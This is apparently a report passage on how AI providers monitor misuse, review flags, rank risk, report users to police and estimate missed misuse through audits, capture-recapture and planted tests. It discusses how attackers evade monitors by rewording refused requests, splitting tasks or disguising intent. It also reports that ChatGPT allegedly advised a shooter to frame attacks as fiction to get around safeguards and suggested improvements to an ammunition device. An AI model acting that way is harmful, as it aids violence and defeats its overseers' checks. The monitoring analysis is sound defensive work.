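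All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It attributes the campaigns to them with "high confidence" but has not released the records outsiders would need to check this. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected its claims. The count of 151 million exchanges does not measure how many were useful for training or how much they improved Alibaba's models. It does show that a very large campaign can continue for weeks against a provider that is looking for it.

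Some copying may leave no accounts to link. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. Those users had their own reasons for using the model and probably did not know that anyone was selling the answers. Anthropic could look for the services that recorded the exchanges, but the requests may contain nothing that points to SenseTime.

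## Reviewing a flag and deciding what to do

Once a monitor has flagged an exchange or linked a group of accounts, the provider has to decide whether the flag is right and what to do about it. Software can refuse a single request by itself, but people usually check a case before the provider closes an account or calls the police.

### From flag to outcome

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review procedure for ChatGPT. After an automated system flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer needs this context because the same sentence could come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a closer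 look.

If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision. Staff investigate in more detail the small share of cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

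An Anthropic team investigates how people misuse Claude. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team also follows up tips from partners and public sources, so some investigations begin without a flag from a monitor. The investigators work out what the user did and how, and try to identify who was responsible. They ban the accounts and may share what they learned with governments, other investigators or the public.

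Suppose that, after the network scan in the invented log, the user asks for code to break into one of the nine machines with outdated software, and the monitor flags the account. A reviewer would check who owns the machines and whether the account had done similar work before. If the customer owns them and is testing its own security, the reviewer can clear the flag. If someone has stolen the customer's API key, the provider should disable the key and warn the customer instead of banning the customer, who is the victim. If the attacker is one of the customer's own users, the provider may have to ask the customer to remove that person.

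The provider can use the outcome of a review to improve the monitor. Confirmed misuse gives it new harmful examples for training, and cleared flags give it harmless examples that the monitor wrongly flagged. But reviewers mostly see what the monitor has already flagged, so a monitor trained only on their decisions may keep missing the same kinds of misuse. Outside tips are useful partly because they don't depend on the monitor.

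### Which cases to review first

Reviewers need to know which flags are most urgent. The monitor's score may not help much, because it often measures how likely harm is rather than how serious it would be. A 20% chance that someone is planning a murder deserves attention before a 95% chance that someone is sending spam.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a risk score that Anthropic developed for people who use its models in cyberattacks. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three components: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Anthropic uses the total to sort accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk.

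Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, because an attack that lacks any necessary ingredient will fail. But if reviewers use such a formula to choose whom to investigate, one component of zero makes the whole score zero, even if the zero only means that nobody has found a victim yet. The table gives an example with invented scores from 0 to 10 for each component. The first two cases resemble ones that Guru and colleagues discuss.

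| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally creates a program that can spread between computers and attack them | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Criminal who has working malware but no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Petty fraudster who received a little help | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Multiplying the components ranks the petty fraudster first and scores the other two at zero. Adding them puts the criminal first and the fraudster last, which is a much better order for an investigator. However, the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who tests a company's security with its permission could also score highly, since harmless intentions do not cancel the other two components. That is acceptable if a high score leads to a review, but a provider that automatically banned everyone above a certain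 score would ban some legitimate testers.

Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The number of methods an account used was a poor guide to its risk, and its correlation with the score was only 0.27. One group that ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack by itself.

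The strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to detect methods associated with high scores.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The researchers accept that the share may have risen partly because investigators got better at finding serious cases. They also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which supports their interpretation, though better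 detection could explain some of that increase too.

The study is also a limited test of ranking. All 832 accounts in it had already been banned, while a real queue of flags may consist mostly of innocent users. The study therefore can't show how often the score would put an innocent user at the top of the queue.

### Choosing an action

Providers can respond to a flag in several ways, and often combine them.

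| Action | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | It works immediately, and a mistake usually costs the user one answer | An attacker learns what the monitor catches and can reword the request |
| Use a weaker model | The user still gets some help | The answer may be worse, or the weaker model may still be able to do harm |
| Warn the user, end the chat or pause the account | It may be enough to stop someone careless or impulsive | A determined attacker may hide their purpose better next time |
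| Check the user's identity | It makes returning after a ban harder and can help professionals get access | It costs users privacy, and criminals can use stolen or false documents |
| Ban the account | It ends all access through that account | An innocent user may lose their work, and a guilty one may open another account |
| Notify other companies | It can stop someone from simply moving to another provider | A mistake can follow the user to other services |
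| Report the user to the police | Police can search a home or seize a weapon, which a provider can't do | A mistaken report can lead to an arrest, and people may stop discussing violent thoughts |

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer a provider should be before it acts. Suppose an action prevents an amount of harm *H* if the flag is right and causes an amount *C* if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the flag is right, the action does more good than harm on average when

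*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose refusing a request prevents 99 units of harm if the flag is right and causes 1 unit if it is wrong. Refusing is then worthwhile if the flag has more than a 1% chance of being right. If a correct ban prevents 300 units and a mistaken one causes 100, the provider should be at least 25% sure before banning. The monitor in the earlier example had a precision of 1.8%, which would justify refusals but not bans. These harm values are invented, and in practice a provider can estimate them only roughly, especially for rare disasters.

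If a flagged account belongs to a group, banning it immediately stops its activity but may alert the people who run the other accounts. Waiting gives investigators time to find the whole group, but the misuse continues in the meantime. That may be reasonable for a spam network, but it would be very hard to defend if somebody's life were at risk.

### Weaker answers without notice

A provider also has to decide whether to tell users when it acts. Anthropic changed its policy on this within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, that a less capable model would silently handle some requests about advanced AI development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Someone using Fable 5 to build another AI system could therefore get a worse answer without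 knowing why.

AI researchers objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI development itself and let everyone else use it. The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give programmers using the API a reason for each refusal. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to create competing AI systems, and partly because it did not want foreign adversaries to improve their AI at the expense of the United States.

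Hiding an intervention from the user can make a monitor harder to evade. An attacker who sees every refusal can keep changing a request until it gets through, while one who receives a weaker answer from another model may not realise that a monitor has intervened. But secrecy also prevents innocent users from appealing. A researcher might blame a weak answer on a flaw in their own work, or an evaluator might publish a test of Fable 5 that partly measured another model. Telling users that a different model answered avoids most of this harm without revealing exactly how the monitor works.

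### Verified access for security work

Blocking every request for penetration testing would stop defenders from finding weaknesses in their own systems, but allowing every one would also help criminals. Anthropic therefore blocks activities such as ransomware development and large-scale data theft on its most capable models, while its Cyber Verification Program lets defensive practitioners keep using its models for riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, as Guru and colleagues describe.

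As with biology researchers, verification can change this balance. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from the general public for attack code is malicious, and one in 50,000 from verified testers. For every malicious request it stopped, a complete block would turn away 999 legitimate requests from the public but 49,999 from verified testers, so the provider has a much better reason to let the testers through.

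Verifying who someone is does not show what they intend to do. An employee could misuse approved access, or a thief could steal the credentials. Monitoring verified users is therefore still worthwhile, although their legitimate work can be expected to include attack code. Independent researchers and students who have no employer to vouch for them may have trouble proving that their work is legitimate. A provider that accepts only large companies may exclude people who find many of the weaknesses that others need to fix.

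### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed later that month.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, an automated system detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had violated OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

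The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system to detect banned users who returned, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the information to the police.

The software flagged the first account and people reviewed it, but they decided that it did not meet the threshold for calling the police. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision. OpenAI failed to detect the second account, and changing the referral threshold alone would not have helped find it, though a referral in June 2025 might have made the second account matter less. O'Leary does not mention whether any monitor flagged violent content on the second account before the attack.

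OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers no longer need to know all of the target, means and timing of an attack to refer a user, because the user may never discuss those details with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. The company had begun consulting experts on the criteria several months before the letter, so some of the changes may have preceded the killings. O'Leary did not mention in the letter whether OpenAI had rechecked older bans. A provider that lowers its threshold could do so if it has kept the records.

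Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. The police would have needed grounds to act, and an attack eight months away may not have been imminent. But the eight-month gap also shows a weakness in requiring imminent danger before making a referral, since a person can become more dangerous long after the reviewer has closed the case.

A lower threshold also leads to more mistaken reports. In an invented example, reviewers assess 2,000 worrying accounts, and four of the users will later attack someone. A strict rule refers 20 accounts to the police, including one of the four, while a looser rule refers 300, including three. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop two more attacks, but it also reports 297 people who would not have attacked anyone, compared with 19 under the strict rule. Choosing between the rules requires judging how much harm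 a mistaken report does, which depends partly on how the police respond.

### What courts, regulators and OpenAI have done since

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it was negligent not to report the shooter. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's government then filed its own suit in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

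On 3 December, a US judge ordered that most of the shooter's ChatGPT logs be made public on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. OpenAI had argued for keeping the logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law that protects electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown the US law applied to ChatGPT. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was negligent.

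According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones had already reported that, in some of the conversations, ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by describing attacks as fictional. Citing unnamed sources, the magazine also reported that ChatGPT had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made. If these accounts are accurate, the model also failed to refuse when it should have, and changing the rule for police referrals would not fix that.

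British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In June, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

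OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. On 30 October, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI had also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The number alone is not enough to tell whether the new criteria find more dangerous people or just produce more reports.

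In two Florida cases, reports from AI companies led to criminal charges. In March 2026, a man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. In the second case, Anthropic reported a woman who had told Claude about violent ideas, and she now faces a felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

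These cases show that a report can quickly lead to an arrest, but not how many attacks such reports prevent, because nobody knows what either person would have done otherwise.

### How much a small number of reviews could catch

People can read only a tiny share of a large provider's traffic, but reading that share might be enough to contain some kinds of catastrophic misuse. This is most likely to work for harm that requires a lot of help. Someone with little training who wanted to make a biological weapon might need answers to hundreds of questions, and catching just one early enough would let the provider ban the user and call the police.

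Suppose automatic monitors rank all requests, and people review the most suspicious 0.1%. If each harmful request has a probability *q* of being in that group, and misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful requests is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Even if *q* is only 5%, the chance rises quickly with the number of requests:

| Harmful requests needed | Chance that people review at least one |
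|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Reviewing 0.1% of 10 million requests a day would take about 330 hours at two minutes each, or a day's work for 42 people. A provider could reduce this by removing dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to verified users. If that model received 100,000 requests a day, reviewing the same share would mean checking only 100, which would take just over three hours. Verification would also make it harder for a banned user to return.

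Cybercrime is different because many skilled hackers already exist and a model mostly makes their work cheaper. Missing a few harmful requests may therefore do limited damage, so the provider can focus on keeping total misuse low. For example, it might introduce identity checks if its estimate of the damage passed a certain level.

The calculation depends heavily on misses being independent. An attacker who finds a way to make every request look harmless could send 100 of them as safely as one. If half of all attackers had such a method, the provider would catch only about half of the attackers, however many requests they sent. Using several different monitors makes this harder, but monitors' weaknesses under adaptive attack suggest that it would not always work.

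More capable models may also need fewer requests to do serious harm. If ten were enough, a *q* of 5% would give only a 40% chance of catching the attacker. AI agents complicate the count because one instruction can start a long series of actions. These actions give a monitor more to examine, but an agent may finish the task before a person has read the first flag, so human review has to work with automatic controls that can pause the agent.

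The more attackers there are, the more likely the provider is to miss at least one. If 200 people each sent 100 harmful requests, and the provider had a 99.4% chance of catching each person, the chance that at least one escaped would still be about 70%. The provider could respond to the first few confirmed attempts by reviewing more requests or closing the service. This would help if the attempts came one after another, but much less if many people tried at the same time.

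The argument also assumes that reviewers can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. A request for help with a virus could come from a vaccine researcher, and a tired reviewer might clear a dangerous request that looks similar. If reviewers are too strict, biology students may move to a competitor with weaker monitoring. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which this kind of review does not cover.

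A provider can test part of the argument before relying on it. It could ask biologists and experts on language models to send 50 varied harmful requests while trying to avoid review. If they often avoided it, the provider would know that its estimate of *q* was too high or that the misses were not independent. The test should also measure how long reviewers take to respond, because catching a harmful request does little good if the attacker already has the rest of the answers.

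## Measuring how much misuse is caught

A provider can count the accounts it bans and the flags its reviewers confirm, but not the misuse that nobody noticed, so it can't calculate recall. If reviewers confirm 90 harmful exchanges in a day, the provider's records would look the same whether the monitors missed 10 others (90% recall) or 910 (9% recall).

### What ban and appeal counts show

Anthropic publishes ban and appeal counts for each half-year on its Transparency Hub web page. The table combines the figures from February 2025 with the updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

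| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

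The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. People may have misused Claude more, or Anthropic may have become better at catching them. The same people may also have opened more accounts. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts, and the distillation campaigns used thousands. If a provider bans one owner's 5,000 accounts and then the 5,000 that replace them, the count rises by 10,000 for a single case.

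Many of the bans may have nothing to do with harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban, so the count would include a student banned for doing so to get help with homework. Until August 2025, the Transparency Hub mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on how people may use its models. Since January 2026 it has also mentioned the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Anthropic may have counted such bans all along, so the new wording doesn't necessarily explain the rise.

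Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show more clearly how a count depends on the detection tools used. The company sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second. It described only matching uploads against known files for the first period, but also mentioned classifiers for the second. More people used Claude by then, so better detection may not account for the whole increase. But the later count probably includes new material that file matching would have missed, and readers could not have learned of that material from the earlier count.

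The reversal figures don't give a false-positive rate either, because calculating one requires knowing how many harmless accounts Anthropic has and how many of those it banned. Reversals are a little more useful for estimating precision. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the 42,000 reversals in early 2026 would mean about 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. If only one in 20 did, the number of mistaken bans would be 840,000, or about 7%.

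Nobody outside Anthropic knows which is closer to the truth. Some innocent users will open another account because that is quicker than appealing, and some guilty users will appeal and may persuade a reviewer. An appeal may also concern a ban from the previous half-year. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026, which could mean that Anthropic banned people more carelessly, reviewed appeals more carefully, or corrected one large mistake.

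European law also requires reports, but only for some services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. Anthropic notes that the official template does not always suit this kind of service. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* includes ChatGPT Search. Such reports count what a company did about content it had found, so, like the ban counts, they do not measure how much misuse it missed.

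### What threat reports add

Threat reports describe individual cases in much more detail. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical. They are also limited to cases that Anthropic caught, as are the 832 banned accounts in its study of cyber misuse.

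Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations in the report. It found seven through its own detection systems and investigations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led it to an eighth, which produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. It found the ninth, a campaign of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics, after OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service.

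Anthropic's monitors had apparently not found those two operations when the tips arrived. But two out of nine is not a miss rate, because it leaves out every operation that both Anthropic and its informants missed. Tips are also more likely when outsiders can observe the misuse, as journalists can with a radio broadcast, than when someone privately asks a chatbot for help with a fraud.

A flag on one request can also uncover a much larger operation. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on virus research. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Unusually, Anthropic knew that it was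 missing some of the activity.

The report rarely gives both the start of an operation and the date of the ban, so outsiders can't calculate how long most operations lasted. One hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys for a month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic disrupted all the cases in December or later, so that network ran for at least 11 weeks after this sign of coordination. It published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic considers the disruption early because few real people seem to have read them.

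A ban achieves less when the user has already finished more of the work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local machines with other models, so the ban stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance. Anthropic found another project, which profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf, while it was still a pilot, yet each project counts as one disrupted operation.

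Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published web domains and account names, and matched a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa word for word with text that Claude had written. The surveillance project in the Gulf resembled a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. However, only Anthropic can see the conversations that connect these public traces to Claude. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of institutions, countries and most biological agents to protect the scientists, so outsiders can check almost nothing there. Press coverage such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) relied on the company's account.

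Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and attributes this to their stronger safeguards. That may be right, but a provider whose monitors missed such activity would report the same result.

### OpenAI's October 2026 report

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations. Both had tried to reach the public, which made them easier for outsiders to check. A Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and spread false stories about Ukraine. An Iranian group used seven invented journalists to place articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States.

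Several of the Russian group's stories had already attracted attention. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions a March fact-check of a false video about Ecuadorians being recruited to fight for Ukraine. In May, Bolivia's government denied a fake recording about an imminent water shut-off. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events that featured a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian outlet reported one of these events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to coverage of it.

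These public records confirm that the events happened, but not that the Russian group caused them. OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for things they had not done. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and people writing such reports have a reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI identified almost 100 articles by the Iranian group's invented journalists but did not name the outlets that published them. Reporters named some of the outlets, and NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, which later removed their author pages. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The operation therefore lasted about 15 months, though the dates alone don't show when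 its members started using ChatGPT or when OpenAI first noticed them.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI to save work had helped get the Russians caught. A group that described its whole operation to a chatbot would be much easier to identify than one that used it only to correct grammar. Published cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators.

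Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spread, from 1 (confined to one community on one platform) to 6. OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings can help a provider decide which cases mattered most, but they don't measure the share of operations the provider caught.

Outside checks can change such a rating. In October 2024, OpenAI rated an earlier operation 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. Outsiders could correct this mistake because the websites were public, but they have no similar way to discover an operation that OpenAI missed.

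### Random audits

The most direct way to look for missed misuse is to have people read a random sample of the exchanges that the monitor did not flag. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 and find no harm. If a share *p* of all unflagged exchanges were harmful, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If a provider reviews a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges and finds none harmful, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of its unflagged exchanges are harmful. If the true harmful share is *p*, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. For a sample of *n* exchanges with no harmful ones, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

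On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a limit of 0.1% allows for about 10,000 missed cases a day. If the monitor had caught 90, its recall could be anywhere from just under 1% to 100%. To bring the limit down to one in a million, reviewers would have to read about 3 million exchanges without finding any harm, which would take 100,000 hours at two minutes each.

Random audits work much better for common misuse. If 2% of unflagged exchanges were spam, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 examples, enough to put the true rate between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%.

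The provider is more likely to find missed misuse if it samples more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose 100,000 exchanges scored just below the monitor's threshold, and reviewers read 3,000 of them and find six harmful ones. That rate of 0.2% implies about 200 in the whole group. This leaves out exchanges with low scores, where the best-disguised misuse is likely to be. The provider still needs to sample those separately, and finding no misuse in a sample of 3,000 from nearly 10 million would again be consistent with almost 10,000 misses.

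An audit also depends on how many harmful exchanges the auditors recognise. If they recognise only half of those they read, the limit doubles to 0.2%. They may recognise none if an attacker has split the task into harmless-looking requests, so some audits should sample whole accounts instead of single exchanges. A language model could read 3 million exchanges and pass the suspicious ones to people, but then the audit would miss whatever the model missed. Audits also cannot cover text that the provider did not store.

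### Comparing two monitors

A provider can estimate the total amount of misuse by applying a method called capture-recapture to two monitors that screen the same traffic. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark them and check how many marked ones are in a later catch.

Suppose reviewers confirm 200 harmful cases flagged by monitor A and 150 flagged by monitor B, and 60 cases appear in both sets. B caught 60 of A's 200, or 30%. If B is equally good at catching the cases that A missed, its 150 cases are 30% of the total, so there must be about 500:

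total ≈ (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

| | Flagged by B | Not flagged by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged by A | 90 | 210 (estimated) | 300 (estimated) |
| Total | 150 | 350 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

The monitors together found 290 cases and missed about 210. A's recall is about 40%, B's is 30%, and their combined recall is 58%. Because the overlap depends partly on chance, the 95% range for the total number of cases is about 420 to 580.

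That range assumes that the monitors make independent errors, which is unlikely. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to catch the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose there were another 700 harmful cases that neither monitor could detect. A and B would still flag the same 290 cases between them, and the formula would still give 500, but the true total would be 1,200 and A's recall would be about 17%.

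The method can also overestimate. If A mostly caught fraud and B mostly caught hacking, they might have only 10 cases in common, and the formula would give a total of 3,000. False flags also inflate the estimate because they rarely overlap. Suppose 50 of each monitor's flags were wrong and reviewers had not removed them. The true counts would be 150 and 100, still with 60 in common, so the estimate should have been 250 instead of 500.

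A provider can reduce these errors by comparing monitors that work in different ways, such as a classifier that reads text and a system that checks payment details and network addresses. With a third source, such as outside tips, the provider can also check whether some pairs overlap more than they would by chance. Adding sources still can't reveal cases that all of them are certain to miss, so when monitors share blind spots, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

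### Planted tests

In a planted test, the provider knows which cases are harmful because its own testers created them. Suppose testers carry out 200 harmful tasks, each through a separate ordinary-looking account, and the monitor flags 170. Its recall on these tasks is 85%, with a 95% range of about 79% to 89%. The benchmarks described earlier work in much the same way, but a planted test on the live service can also measure what happens after a flag. If reviewers confirm 140 of the 170 flags and ban 120 of the accounts, the whole system has stopped 60% of the test accounts.

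The reviewers must not know which accounts belong to testers, or they may review those accounts more carefully. The provider also has to keep the model's harmful answers within the test, and remove the planted cases from its misuse statistics afterwards.

Recall measured on planted tasks can be used to estimate real misses only if real misuse resembles those tasks. If the monitor caught 90 real cases and its recall is 85%, there should have been about 106 in total, so it missed about 16. If real attackers disguised their requests better and the monitor caught only 45% of them, the total would be 200 and it would have missed 110. Testers can imitate only methods they know or can invent, and their test accounts may be unusually easy to spot if they are new and do nothing except misbehave.

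When testing a monitor, the provider should mix harmful tasks with weeks of ordinary use and include some adaptive tests by people who know the monitor. The test still measures recall only against those testers. It is most useful for finding faults, such as a language in which the monitor hardly works, and for checking whether an update has made the system worse. A random audit is less precise for rare misuse but samples what people really do, so the two methods can partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

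### Time to ban and other measures

Some useful measures don't require the provider to know how much misuse it missed. One is the time between an account's first harmful exchange and its ban. Measuring from the first flag instead shows how quickly reviewers work, but leaves out any weeks of misuse before that flag.

The average time taken to ban an account can be misleading. If a provider bans nine accounts after an hour and one after 60 days, the average is about six days, although the typical account lasted an hour. Publishing the median and the slowest tenth of cases would be more informative. The average also leaves out accounts that the provider never caught, so it can rise when monitoring improves. A provider that finds a group active for a year will report a longer average than one that never finds it.

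How quickly a provider bans a user matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. An influence operation may need months to build an audience, so a ban after one day would be quick. The same ban would be far too late for one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, which took about three hours to get from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud system. The provider could therefore also record how far each user had got, for example whether a fraudster had only drafted a message or had already received money.

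It would also help to know how many banned users return, how soon they return, and how many confirmed cases began with an outside tip. If tips accounted for a growing share of serious cases, the provider's own monitors might be falling behind. The provider should also publish what share of its traffic it can't review at all, because even perfect recall on the rest wouldn't show how much misuse the unreviewed traffic contains.

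These figures are easier to interpret if the provider keeps its definitions fixed and reports each type of harm separately. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million bans would be much more informative if readers knew how many were for fraud, how many for hacking and how many for using Claude in a country where it isn't offered.

### Whether outside assessors can check

A provider that measures how much misuse it fails to catch also has an interest in the result. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations also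 publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

It is unclear whether either arrangement extends to misuse monitoring. Access like an employee's could allow it, but most employees at Anthropic can't read users' conversations. The assessors at OpenAI each work within an agreed scope, so they can examine its monitors only if that scope includes them. Both arrangements could produce valuable work on how models behave without anyone checking how many harmful users the company misses.

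An assessor could check a good deal without reading private text. It could design planted tests, keep the list of test accounts secret from reviewers, and count how many of those accounts the company bans. It could also check the definitions behind the published figures and measure the time between an account's first flag and its ban. A random audit is harder because somebody has to read conversations that no monitor flagged. The company's approved reviewers could read them, while the assessor chooses the sample and adds planted cases to see whether the reviewers notice them.

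## Understanding how user feedback changes a system

Ordinary use can also change a system, so a provider could catch everyone who misuses it and still end up with a worse system. Some of these changes affect every user, while others affect only one person or one conversation.

### How use gets back into a system

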